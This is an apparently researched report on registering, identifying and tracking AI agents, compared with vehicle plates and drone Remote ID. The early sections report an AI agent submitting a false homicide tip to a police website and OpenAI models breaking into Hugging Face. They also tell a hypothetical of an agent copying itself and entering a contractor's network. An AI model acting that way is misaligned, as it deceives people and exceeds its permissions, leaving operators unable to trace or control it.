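# Registration, identification and tracking of deployed AI agents

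## What it means to register, identify and track an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with limited human direction, such as buying goods, filling in forms, posting messages and writing code. Registration, identification and tracking are ways of finding out which agent did something and who is responsible for it. Governments have long required registration for cars and aircraft, and more recently for drones. Software publishers sign their programs so that a computer can check where a program came from. Legislators, standards bodies and researchers now propose registers, identifiers and checkable credentials for agents.

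The Philadelphia police have a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can leave tips about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026 the site received a false tip that appeared to come from someone with information about one of the murders. The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, whose task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip and who had sent it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the form in the site's records, labelled as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

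Online shops can also have trouble telling whether an AI agent placed an order. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, so every request that reaches Amazon comes from the customer's own machine. Browsers normally send a user-agent string, a short text that names the software, with each request. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray on the lawsuit that followed, reports that Amazon had told Perplexity its AI products could not use the store, and that Perplexity declined to send a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Identifying the agent matters more when it breaks into a system, as OpenAI's models did to the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026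 (Fortune, 2026).

Many agents are hard to recognise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Seven published stable user-agent strings and the network addresses their traffic comes from. Six used strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and sent their traffic from home or local addresses, which makes them look like people. The index is based on public documents, not tests of the agents, and its count of products is a poor guide to shares of traffic. More agents have since begun to prove their origin, but Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that others act inside the customer's own browser or phone, where a service may see an ordinary logged-in customer while software does the clicking.

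### Agents and the people around them

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory. One product can run as thousands of instances at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an instance to a running program on a computer, which the operating system tells apart from other running programs by a number. The paper distinguishes between instances of the same agent because they can have different users and behave differently, and so may deserve different treatment.

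The people and companies involved with an agent have three roles. The provider builds the agent and offers it to others. The operator runs it. Many laws call the operator the "deployer", but *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to give each instance an identifier, uses that word for companies such as OpenAI that run AI systems for users. The principal is the legal person, human or corporate, on whose behalf the agent acts and who answers for it. One party can hold all three roles, as Anthropic did in Philadelphia. With Comet, Perplexity is the provider and the shopper is both operator and principal. If the shopper instead hired an errand firm with its own agents, the firm would be the operator and the shopper would presumably still be the principal, though that could be disputed.

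Every AI agent must have a principal because, as *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes, an agent has no legal personhood. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how easily one can lose sight of the principal. A household lets its agent speed up the internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, and these bring in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The agents that surveyed the neighbouring networks no longer exist. One of the routes was approved by something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, and nobody admits to running it.

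### Five things that often go under one name

Registering an AI agent means entering it on a maintained list, the register, which links identifiers to agents and to the people responsible for them. Identifying an agent means using a mark, such as a number or a code, that refers to its entry. Authentication proves that the mark is genuine and belongs to the agent that bears it. The Digital Government Hub quotes NIST, the US standards agency, as saying that a claimant "proves possession and control" of something tied to an account. Tracking an agent means keeping a running record of what it does or where it goes. Attribution traces a particular act back to the agent that did it and to the agent's principal. Arbel and colleagues call the link from an AI's actions to a human principal "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers.

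Registration, identification, authentication, tracking and attribution can each exist without the others. An owner can register a car and leave it in a barn for ten years, where nobody tracks it. If a thief copies the plate of a similar car, cameras can read the plate but it leads to a stranger, so there is identification without authentication. A mechanic who checks the chassis number can authenticate the car against its papers without knowing who drove it last night. Cameras can track a car without plates along a motorway by its colour and dents. A driver who stops after a collision and gives a name provides attribution without a register.

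Registration, identification, tracking and attribution can occur separately for drones, much as they can for AI agents. An owner may register a drone and then fly it without any marking. A drone that broadcasts a number identifies itself to anyone nearby with a receiver, but another drone could send the same number. A drone that holds a secret key could prove to a warehouse that it is the same one that made contact yesterday, without appearing on any government's list. Radar can track a drone whose owner is unknown. Police who find the pilot holding the controller can attribute the flight to that person without any of the other steps.

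These situations are common with AI agents. Anthropic could attribute the Philadelphia tip, although the police had no indication of where it came from. A user-agent string identifies an agent but doesn't authenticate it, since any program can send any string. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, so a website can authenticate them, but the signature identifies only the product, not the user who gave the order. A shop can use its logs to track a visitor through forty pages without suspecting that the visitor is software. A company could list its agent in a public register and still run unmarked copies of it.

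Authorisation is the separate question of whether an agent may do what it is trying to do. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) lists identification, authentication and authorisation as separate principles. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is making a request gives a service very little basis for deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority for an action without learning who granted it.

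### Keys, signatures, certificates and revocation

Software authentication usually relies on a key pair, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps one secret and publishes the other. A program computes a digital signature from a message and the secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. This method assumes that nobody can forge a valid signature in a practical amount of time without the secret key, and that the holder does not lose that key. The second assumption is less reliable in practice.

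ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. It was the only one of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests.

A public key alone does not show who holds it. A swindler can generate a key pair in a second and publish the public key under a bank's name. To guard against this, a certificate authority checks who holds a key and signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to that holder until a given date. The recipient checks the signature using the authority's own public key, which web browsers, for example, have built in. The recipient still has to trust the authority, because a careless or corrupt one will certify the swindler. A credential applies the same idea more broadly. It is a signed statement about an agent or its principal that others can check, for instance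 that a certain company stands behind the agent, or that the agent may spend up to £200.

An authority needs a way to revoke, or withdraw, a certificate if its key leaks or its holder turns out to be dishonest. It cannot delete every copy, but it can publish a list of revoked certificates or answer queries about them. Software that doesn't check will keep accepting a revoked certificate until it expires, which is one reason to give certificates short validity periods.

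A valid signature proves an agent's identity but does not guarantee its behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model given the same input twice may respond differently each time. An agent that an attacker has hijacked still produces valid signatures.

### From the act back to a person

If an agent damages a stranger's business, the stranger can use a register to find out whom to hold responsible only if four conditions are met. The agent must have carried an identifier. Somebody, usually whoever runs the site where the damage happened, must have recorded that identifier. The register entry under it must be correct, and the entry must lead to a person whom a court or regulator can hold responsible. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* suggests that NIST has a similar path in mind, in which an auditor can use logs to trace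 an action to the non-human identity that performed it, and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

Write C for the agent carrying an identifier, R for somebody recording it, E for a correct entry and H for a person who can be held responsible. Then

P(traced) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(E | C, R) × P(H | C, R, E)

The upright bar means "given that". With made-up numbers, the product might be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48. Although each factor is at least 0.7, the stranger would get no answer slightly more than half the time.

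The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so the effect of a government's effort depends on which factor it improves. Making the register perfect, which moves P(E | C, R) from 0.95 to 1, raises the total only to 0.50. If instead the chance that a correct entry leads to someone who can be held responsible rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the total rises to 0.62.

P(C) covers only agents that do harm, which are not a representative sample of all agents. If 90% of the agents that cause accidents carry an identifier but only 20% of those sent out to steal do, the chance of tracing a theft drops to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11 (again with invented numbers). An inspector who sampled ordinary traffic would still find the scheme working very well. The conditions after the bars matter for a related reason. People who would lie to a register are also likely to remove the identifier, so the rate of false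 entries across the whole register is the wrong figure to use for P(E | C, R).

There is little data to replace the invented figures. The best available figure for how many agents carry an identifier is probably the index's 7 out of 30, with the weaknesses already mentioned. On recording, Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, the secret codes that give one program access to another's service. Agents that share a key leave the same mark in the log, so even a faultless log can't show which of them acted.

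The law determines whether tracing an AI agent leads to someone who can be held responsible. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shopped on Amazon for users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, that "whoever" means a person, and that the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user, with the assistant as a tool. They left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The holding is narrow. It relies on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, it leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as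 a contract, and the judges wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Still, even a perfect trace in that case would have identified the customer using the assistant, not Perplexity, the provider Amazon wanted to hold responsible.

Tracing can also succeed without a register. Anthropic knew about the Philadelphia tip because the agent was its own, and investigators can use payment records and network addresses. The 0.48 is therefore only the chance of tracing an agent through the register, and a register's value depends on how many cases it solves that those other routes would not.

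### Questions to put to any regime

Rules for cars, drones, aircraft and signed code differ on these matters, as do the proposals for agents. The same seven questions apply to each.

- Who must take part? This depends on what the regime is for. Flanagan lists liability, better service for the agent's user, security, and the commercial worries of sites whose advertisements an agent never looks at. Liability needs a principal. A site that only wants to hand agents a more efficient page may not need to identify them.
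- Who checks? It may be police or an inspector, or it may be a gatekeeper, meaning a party such as a platform, bank or web host that can refuse agents without valid identification.
- What happens to the unmarked? Chan, Kolt and colleagues would let instances without IDs keep using services, perhaps at a limited rate. Loosemore's rule for software that declares itself is "No signature, no entry", but he also wants spending caps, fresh confirmations and receipts on anything consequential, for the agents that arrive looking like customers.
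- Who may look up the owner? Linking an agent to a person does not mean publishing the person's name. The link can sit with a party that opens it only for legal action, or it can disclose no more than that some real person is responsible.
- What did the regime achieve, and would the same thing have happened without it?
- How did people evade it?
- What did it reveal about those who complied? Flanagan's example is a traveller. It is one thing for a company to know that somebody visited several airline websites, and quite another to know that this person told an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview their employer must not hear about.

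## Registration: vehicle registers and number plates

Several proposals for a public register of AI agents resemble the system governments use to register cars. The manufacturer gives each car a permanent vehicle identification number (VIN). The state issues a number plate, which it can replace or withdraw and which other road users can read from a distance. The register links both numbers to a keeper, the person responsible for the car.

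In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a vehicle identification number (VIN) to have seventeen characters, one of them a check digit. To calculate it, a computer converts each letter to a number, multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds the results and takes the remainder after dividing by 11, writing a remainder of 10 as X. The check digit catches most typing errors but doesn't stop a forger, who can do the same calculation because, unlike a digital signature, it involves no secret.

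A plate is even easier to copy, since anyone who sees it knows what to print. The copier risks being caught, because a police officer who looks up the plate also gets the make and colour of the car it belongs to, and can read the VIN through the windscreen on most cars.

A vehicle's registered keeper may not be its owner or the person who was driving. In Britain, a keeper who refuses to tell the police who was driving commits an offence under section 172 of the Road Traffic Act 1988. Without such a rule, police could often trace a car to its keeper and still not find out who was driving.

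### Why most drivers comply

The UK's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) also uses its register of 48 million vehicles to enforce other obligations. It will not tax a car that lacks a valid certificate from the annual roadworthiness test. Since 2011 it has also compared its records with the insurers' database and penalised the keepers of uninsured cars, even parked ones, unless they have declared the car off the road. When a car is sold, its tax ends automatically and the buyer has to pay again before driving it.

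Buyers have reason to check a car's papers, because otherwise they may pay for a stolen car and then lose it. Insurers and lenders check for similar reasons. Police also check vehicles at traffic stops and, increasingly, by camera. Britain has more than 18,000 plate-reading cameras, which record around 90 million plates a day.

### What the register achieved

Researchers can't compare a modern road system with and without registration, because every country with many cars registers them. More modestly, they can estimate how many drivers don't comply. In the summer of 2023 the UK government put cameras at 269 roadside sites and compared the plates with the register. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle excise duty evasion statistics* (2023) put the untaxed share of traffic at 1.3% and the number of untaxed vehicles at 498,000. According to the National Audit Office, vehicle tax brought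 in £9.0 billion in 2025-26, while DVLA collected £113 million in fines and penalties. Most people pay without any enforcement against them, but enforcement doesn't always work on the rest. DVLA clamped more than 150,000 untaxed vehicles in 2025, and GB News' *Car tax issues prompt 28,000 drivers to illegally remove wheel clamps* reported on drivers who took the clamps off.

Many of the cars seem to have been untaxed because paperwork had lapsed. More than half had been untaxed for under two months. The register listed 22% of the untaxed cars as between keepers, against 1% of taxed vehicles, which implies that very roughly a fifth of the between-keeper cars on the road were untaxed, compared with about 1% of the rest. This fits what happened after October 2014, when the government abolished the paper tax disc and stopped tax from passing to the buyer with the car. The untaxed share of traffic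 rose from 0.6% in 2013 to 1.4% in 2015, and the Department for Transport thought the new rules were probably the main reason. Both changes took effect on the same day, so the figures can't show how much each contributed.

The Department for Transport acknowledges that the 2023 survey cannot detect cloned plates, so a car carrying somebody else's number counts as taxed if that person has paid the tax. The 1.3% figure is therefore a good estimate of how many ordinary drivers let their tax lapse, but it is a poor guide to how many criminals could be identified from their plates.

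### What plate cameras added

Plate-reading cameras make it more likely that somebody records a plate, but they don't improve the register. The evidence on whether they reduce crime is mixed. Two randomised experiments tested cameras mounted on patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues assigned camera-equipped patrols to car-theft hot spots and found no detectable effect on theft. The second, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012), found more arrests and more recovered cars but no drop in thefts. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluations, rates such patrols "Ineffective".

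Fixed cameras have done somewhat better. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied one city's network of nearly 100. Police solved more car thefts and robberies after the cameras went up, but the improvement was not statistically significant after accounting for other factors. The most favourable study is a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, who compared 216 police agencies that installed fixed readers with about 1,800 that had not. They reported in City Journal that car theft fell by about 11% in the first year, while other property crime did not fall to a similar degree. The share of thefts that police solved rose by about 16%, but the rise began before the cameras were switched on, so something else probably contributed. Even if the cameras caused the whole rise, a 16% increase on the national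 rate of 8.2% would mean about 13 more solved cases per thousand thefts.

The cameras did not raise the share of stolen cars that police recovered. Mourtgos and Adams point out that a camera helps only if it is working when the stolen car passes, the plate is readable and already on a list of wanted vehicles, and an officer is free to respond.

### Paper tags in Texas

Texas car dealers used to print paper tags for the cars they sold, which served as plates until the metal ones arrived. *The Impact of Fraudulent Temporary Tags to Harris County* (Mahana, 2022) explained that anyone with a dealer's licence number could print these tags through the state's online system, which accepted false details, including made-up vehicle identification numbers. Emmanuel Padilla Reyes used aliases and a stolen identity to get licences for two dealerships that did not exist, King's Ranch Autoland and Texas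 Motor Company. He and his accomplices then sold over 550,000 tags online without selling any cars. In July 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, announced that a judge had sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to pay the state $22 million.

These tags came from the state's own system, so the cars carried an identifier that police could record. But the register entries were unreliable because Texas had let many private dealers write them and had barely checked who the dealers were, much like a certificate authority that signs for anyone who asks.

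Fraudulent tags caused real harm, but its extent is hard to measure. Mahana estimated that they cost Harris County, which includes Houston, over $80 million in tolls and fees. She also reported that criminal incidents involving them rose 306% between the 2016 and 2021 financial years, but the count seems to include incidents with any temporary tag, valid or not. The number of tags printed in the county grew more than eightfold over the same years, from 254,719 to over 2.2 million, so incidents per tag fell by about half.

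In November 2022 Texas introduced a redesigned tag with new security features, but by March 2023 police were calling it easy to counterfeit, according to NBC DFW's timeline. Even a tag that was harder to forge would have done little about tags that the state's own system printed for criminals. Legislators then abolished paper tags. CBS News' *Texas law to replace temporary paper license plates with metal ones* (2025) traced the campaign to the death of Brandon Tsai, a police officer who crashed in 2022 while chasing a car with fraudulent tags. Since 1 July 2025 dealers have had to give buyers metal plates from a stock that the state distributes and tracks.

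Eight months later Alan Rosen, a Harris County constable, told FOX 26 Houston that the change was "a game changer". He also reported more thefts of metal plates, which criminals then put on other cars. In FOX 26 Houston's *Texas got rid of paper tags* (2026), Captain Howard Stinehour of the Burnet County sheriff's office described fake metal plates that lead an officer to a completely different vehicle. These are officers' accounts, not a count, but they suggest that the reform closed the easiest route to fraud and pushed some of it towards copying real plates, an older problem in Britain.

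### Cloned plates and ghost plates

When a car carries a plate cloned from another car, its fines go to the other car's innocent owner, and nobody at the roadside can tell that the plate is cloned. This is worse than a missing plate, which doesn't get the wrong person fined.

The number of people who contacted DVLA about fines and letters for vehicles they did not recognise rose from 7,377 in 2020 to 10,461 in 2024. In *Vehicle Number Plates*, a written answer to Parliament, transport minister Lightwood (2025) warned that these cases are not confirmed cloning and that some come from clerical mistakes. Bodyshop Magazine's *Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (2026) reported 11,394 for 2025 without that warning.

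British plates are easy to get. A seller must register with DVLA and check that the customer is entitled to the number, but nobody checks the seller. A cross-party group of MPs and peers counted 34,455 registered suppliers, many of them working from private homes, and found that some had convictions for violence or fraud. Road Safety GB's *"Explosive" report lays bare the threat posed by ghost plates* (2025) reports the group's estimate that as many as one vehicle in fifteen has a modified, non-compliant plate, a category that includes plates cameras can still read. Regtransfers, which sells plates, complains that press coverage has confused illegal plates with lawful variants.

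Ghost plates are number plates that cameras can't read. A transparent film, for example, may leave the number legible to a person but not to a camera, so the car carries an identifier that goes unrecorded. When Transport for London checked 1,000 vehicles with special cameras, it found non-compliant plates on 41% of licensed taxis. A later round of about 800 checks found 38%. With samples of that size, the drop could easily be chance, though the parliamentary group took it as a sign that enforcement was working. In September 2026 the Department for Transport announced money for a national police coordination centre and trials of goggles that can spot treated plates. It is too early to judge the results.

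New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) photographs the plates of drivers who have no electronic toll tag and mails them a bill. The MTA's *Policy Brief* (2026) put the loss to covered and fake plates at an average of $42 million a year over seven years. In March 2024 city and state police began joint operations against cars with such plates, and by February 2026 they had towed 6,774 vehicles and arrested 1,644 drivers. The towed vehicles owed $60.8 million, about $9,000 each.

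The effect on the total is doubtful. Newsday (2025) obtained figures showing 4.981 million unbillable crossings in 2024, 0.1% fewer than in 2023. The MTA (2025) announced in August that unbillable tolls from ghost plates had dropped 20%, but six months later its own brief described only a slight dip in 2025, after a rise from 2022 to 2024. Streetsblog NYC (2026) gives the 2025 loss as $56 million, well below the 2021 loss and well above the 2018 loss.

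Ghost plates are also the smaller part of New York's problem. Drivers who were billed by post owed over $202 million in 2024. The MTA knew from the register whom to charge, but it had few ways of making them pay.

### Relatives and companies as keepers

New York can suspend the registration of a driver who ignores toll bills. Some of these drivers then register the same car in the name of a relative or friend and immediately return to the road. The new entry is formally correct, but the person it names is a straw principal, somebody whose identity stands in for the real driver's. A bill before the state legislature in early 2026 would let the state block the car's permanent vehicle identification number (VIN) until somebody pays. The debt would then stay with the car even if its plate and registered keeper changed, both of which are easy to arrange.

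Companies can serve the same purpose as relatives. Montana charges no sales tax, and for years car owners from other states have set up Montana companies to hold their cars, often without visiting. The register correctly names the company as owner, so an investigator looking for a person must check the company's filings, which may list only an agent who forwards its mail. Blocking the VIN doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with the car's record. The state would need to require companies to name a person responsible for the vehicle.

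### Who may look up the keeper

Anyone can read a number plate, but only some people may use it to look up a name and address. American states did not always restrict access to these records. In July 1989 Robert Bardo, an obsessed fan, shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her home in Los Angeles. A private investigator had obtained her address for him from California's motor vehicle department.

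Congress responded with the Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994. It forbids state motor vehicle departments from disclosing a driver's name, address and other personal details except for fourteen listed uses. The departments may give these details to police, courts, insurers, manufacturers issuing recalls, and parties to a lawsuit. Private investigators kept their access, but only for the other listed uses. People whose data is obtained unlawfully can sue for at least $2,500.

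Sales of register data continued after the Act. In 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that California's motor vehicle department was making about $50 million a year from selling drivers' information. In Britain, DVLA charges private parking firms £2.50 a record for keepers' details, which it can supply because pursuing a parking charge counts as reasonable cause.

Officials with lawful access have also abused it. Mourtgos and Adams cite an Associated Press count of more than 325 cases over three years in which police forces fired, suspended or pushed out staff for misusing confidential databases, many of them to check on former partners. Minnesota's auditor found in 2013 that over half of the state's 11,000 police users had made suspicious searches. Roughly 100 colleagues looked up one former officer's licence record more than 400 times, and she collected over $1 million in settlements.

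### Plate-reader networks

The 1994 Act restricts what a motor vehicle department may disclose. It does not govern cameras that photograph plates in the street, because they take nothing from the department's records. Flock, the largest American supplier, runs about 120,000 cameras that produce some 20 billion scans a month, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Police use these networks to get an alert when a passing plate matches a list of wanted cars, and to search stored scans to see where a particular car has been.

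Stored plate scans can reveal a driver's identity without the register. If a car is parked outside the same house every night and at the same office every weekday, those two locations are nearly enough to identify its driver. The scans can be linked because every camera reads the same plate number.

Police have misused the networks much as they did the older databases. The Washington Post reported in 2026 that at least 50 officers had been charged with or accused of misuse, and that one Georgia police chief had searched his ex-girlfriend's plates about 600 times. By August 2026, the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against warrantless searches, had collected more than 140 examples of abuse and error. It had also documented at least 31 innocent drivers whom police stopped because of a plate-reader mistake. About a third of those mistakes were camera misreads, and most of the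 others were human errors such as typing in the wrong plate.

Search logs are meant to deter abuse, but they depend on officers to fill them in properly. In one Missouri city, 85% of searches had a one-word explanation, and fewer than 3% cited a criminal case. Milwaukee prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective, whose job included investigating a colleague's misuse, for twenty searches he had logged as "test" or "training".

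American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search the stored scans. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). He accepted that such surveillance could become too intrusive, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so (WHRO, 2026). The plaintiffs appealed to the Fourth Circuit. In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they obtain from a company the location history of every phone that was in an area.

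On 1 October, Judge Sara Hill relied on *Chatrie* to throw out plate-reader evidence in an Oklahoma drug case (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*). A deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of location data with more than fifty sightings in several states. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, read the recent cases as a trend against such searches. Two weeks later, Sanders (2026) reported in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that an Alabama federal judge, Bill Lewis, had found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and allowed the evidence in his own case. Lewis relied on the older rule that a driver on public roads cannot expect his movements to be private.

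State legislatures can settle the question sooner by limiting how long police keep the scans. New Hampshire requires them to delete a scan within three minutes unless it matches a wanted car. Virginia has allowed 21 days since July 2025. The Institute for Justice has drafted a model law that would require a warrant to search scans more than 24 hours old, with exceptions for stolen cars and emergencies. A three-minute limit lets police catch a stolen car as it drives past, but it doesn't help a detective who learns of a robbery the next morning.

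## Compulsory broadcast: Remote ID for drones

People on the ground can't read a number painted on a drone 300 feet up, so the United States requires most drones to broadcast an identifier by radio while they fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wrote the rule, known as Remote ID, calls it a "digital license plate". Unlike a license plate, the broadcast also gives the position of the operator, or at least of the takeoff point.

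The rule, Part 89 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to drones that their owners have to register. The main exception is for drones that weigh 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less and fly only for recreation. An estate agent who photographs a house with a 249-gram drone must therefore comply.

### Three ways to comply

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires most new drones to be "standard Remote ID" aircraft, with a built-in transmitter. An older or home-built drone can instead carry a broadcast module, a separate transmitter, as long as the pilot keeps the drone in sight for the whole flight. A drone with neither may fly only inside an FAA-recognised identification area, such as a model-flying club's field, and the pilot must stay there too. Schools, universities and recognised community organisations can apply for such areas.

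At least once a second from take-off to shutdown, a standard drone broadcasts an identifier, its position, altitude and velocity, the position and altitude of its control station, the time, and whether it is in an emergency. The reported position must be within 100 feet of the true one 95% of the time. The signal uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so a phone can pick it up.

A module broadcasts its own serial number, not the drone's, and the location of the take-off point instead of the control station. If the pilot launches from a car park and then walks away, the module keeps broadcasting the car park's location. An owner can also move one module between several drones.

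The identifier is normally the drone's serial number, assigned by the manufacturer. Part 89 also allows a standard drone to broadcast a session ID, a temporary identifier that the FAA could still link to the owner. Other people with receivers could then no longer tell that two flights were by the same drone. Pilots could not yet use session IDs as of June 2024, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

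### From a serial number to a name

The owner's name is in the FAA's drone register, which the public cannot search, and is not included in the broadcast. The owner must also enter the serial number of the drone or module in the register.

GAO's *Drones* (2024) described how police found the name linked to a drone's serial number. An officer sent the number to an agent in the FAA's Law Enforcement Assistance Program, who looked it up. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents for the whole country, and they also helped with drug-smuggling cases. They typically replied within 48 hours, but most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven police agencies that GAO asked said the wait would significantly delay their response. The tribal, state and local forces it contacted also knew little about Remote ID.

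An officer doesn't always need the pilot's name, though. A standard Remote ID drone broadcasts the pilot's position, so an officer with a receiver in range can walk over and ask for proof of registration if the pilot hasn't left yet.

Access to the register has improved since then. In 2023 the FAA changed its privacy notice so that it could share owners' details for any investigation of a possible offence. A 2025 executive order told the FAA to give federal agencies and local police automated, real-time access to the personal information behind Remote ID signals, according to Autonomy Global's *Will Trump EO on Counter-UAS Unleash Constitutional Wrath?* By January 2026 the FAA had built a lookup tool called DiSCVR, which GAO accepted as meeting one of its recommendations. Agencies within the Department of Homeland Security can use it, but the Justice Department chose not to take part. In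 March 2026 FAA staff showed local police an application for seeing the registration data of drones flying nearby. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own police app by August 2025, but GAO still lists the related recommendation as open.

Police were also unsure whether they could legally listen for drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* explained that intercepting signals to detect or track a drone may fall under the Wiretap Act and a related surveillance statute. In late November 2026 the Justice Department concluded that using radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers mostly does not violate either law, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement*. One of its reasons was that some of these tools capture only publicly accessible information, a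 description that fits Remote ID messages well. A separate interim rule, published in July, lets state and local agencies detect and track drones and in some cases disable them, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

### Why the FAA dropped internet reporting

The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) first proposed a more ambitious system, in which a standard drone would broadcast its data locally and also send them over the internet to a private company, which would make them available online. An advisory committee had failed to agree in 2017 on whether drones should use the internet or local radio. After strong public opposition, the FAA kept only the local broadcast, admitting that it had not anticipated many of the difficulties with the network requirement. It argued that local broadcast was cheaper and simpler, worked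 without an internet connection, and was less likely to fail everywhere at once because of an attack or an outage.

Because of that choice, a broadcast that nobody receives leaves no record. If a drone breaks a skylight at night and there is no receiver in the neighbourhood, the building's owner learns nothing, even though the pilot has complied fully and the register entry is correct. In the earlier formula, P(R | C), the chance that somebody records the identifier, is then close to zero. Internet reporting would have raised that chance, but it would also have given private companies a history of every law-abiding pilot's flights.

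Commercial operators told GAO that short-range broadcasts cannot support traffic management for drones flying beyond their pilots' sight, because that requires live data over a network. The FAA expected industry to add network reporting voluntarily, but a commercial drone group told GAO that there was little willingness to do so. In May 2026 the FAA said that Part 108, its planned rule for such flights, would provide the way forward. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

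The European Union made broadcasts compulsory on 1 January 2024 for most new drones sold with a European class label, apart from the lightest, and for drones that fly under a special authorisation. These drones broadcast the operator's registration number as well as their own serial number, so the broadcast can be linked to a responsible person. The owner enters the registration number into the drone, which checks it for consistency. The EU also requires network reporting, but only in designated zones called U-space.

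### Delays, then partial compliance

The FAA published the rule in January 2021 and gave manufacturers until September 2022 and pilots until 16 September 2023 to comply. Four days before the pilots' deadline, it announced a six-month delay in enforcement because broadcast modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for identification areas. The grace period ended on 16 March 2024. Wylie (2024) reported in *Drone Manufacturers Tested for Remote ID Compliance* that SkySafe, a company that sells drone-tracking data, tested seven manufacturers at about that time and found five not compliant.

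A year later, in April 2025, many registrations still had no Remote ID number, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), published by ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 (mostly commercial) | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |

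These percentages don't show how many drones broadcast. Some registered drones are probably unused, and others may be broadcasting a number that their owners never entered in the register. A receiver can pick up the signal from these drones, but the register has no name for it.

Receivers in the field can't show how many drones fail to broadcast Remote ID either, because they detect only the drones that do. From November 2023 to November 2024, ASSURE's researchers ran seven receivers at five sites, four in Indiana and one at Daytona Beach, Florida. They logged about 1,500 different serial numbers and more than 5,000 flights. The British roadside survey could photograph untaxed cars, but an equivalent survey of drones would need radar or cameras next to the receivers, and nobody seems to have published one of any size.

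Two-thirds of the messages in the study came from within a mile of the receiver, and fewer than 0.5% from more than ten miles away. The researchers did not fly a known drone at known distances, so part of this pattern may reflect where people fly. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied the receivers, estimates a range of about three nautical miles in towns and seven in the country. A phone presumably has a shorter range than a mounted antenna. Part 89 requires manufacturers to maximise the range within the limits for unlicensed radio, but it sets no minimum, and the researchers noticed wide differences between manufacturers.

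A follow-on study uses 166 sensors at 64 locations. DroneXL (2026) reported that five models from the Chinese manufacturer DJI made up 54% of the drones the study detected. The most common, the Mini 4 Pro, weighs just under the 250-gram threshold with its standard battery, so many of its owners could lawfully fly without broadcasting. This suggests that much of the compliance comes from a few manufacturers' default settings and relatively little from pilots' decisions.

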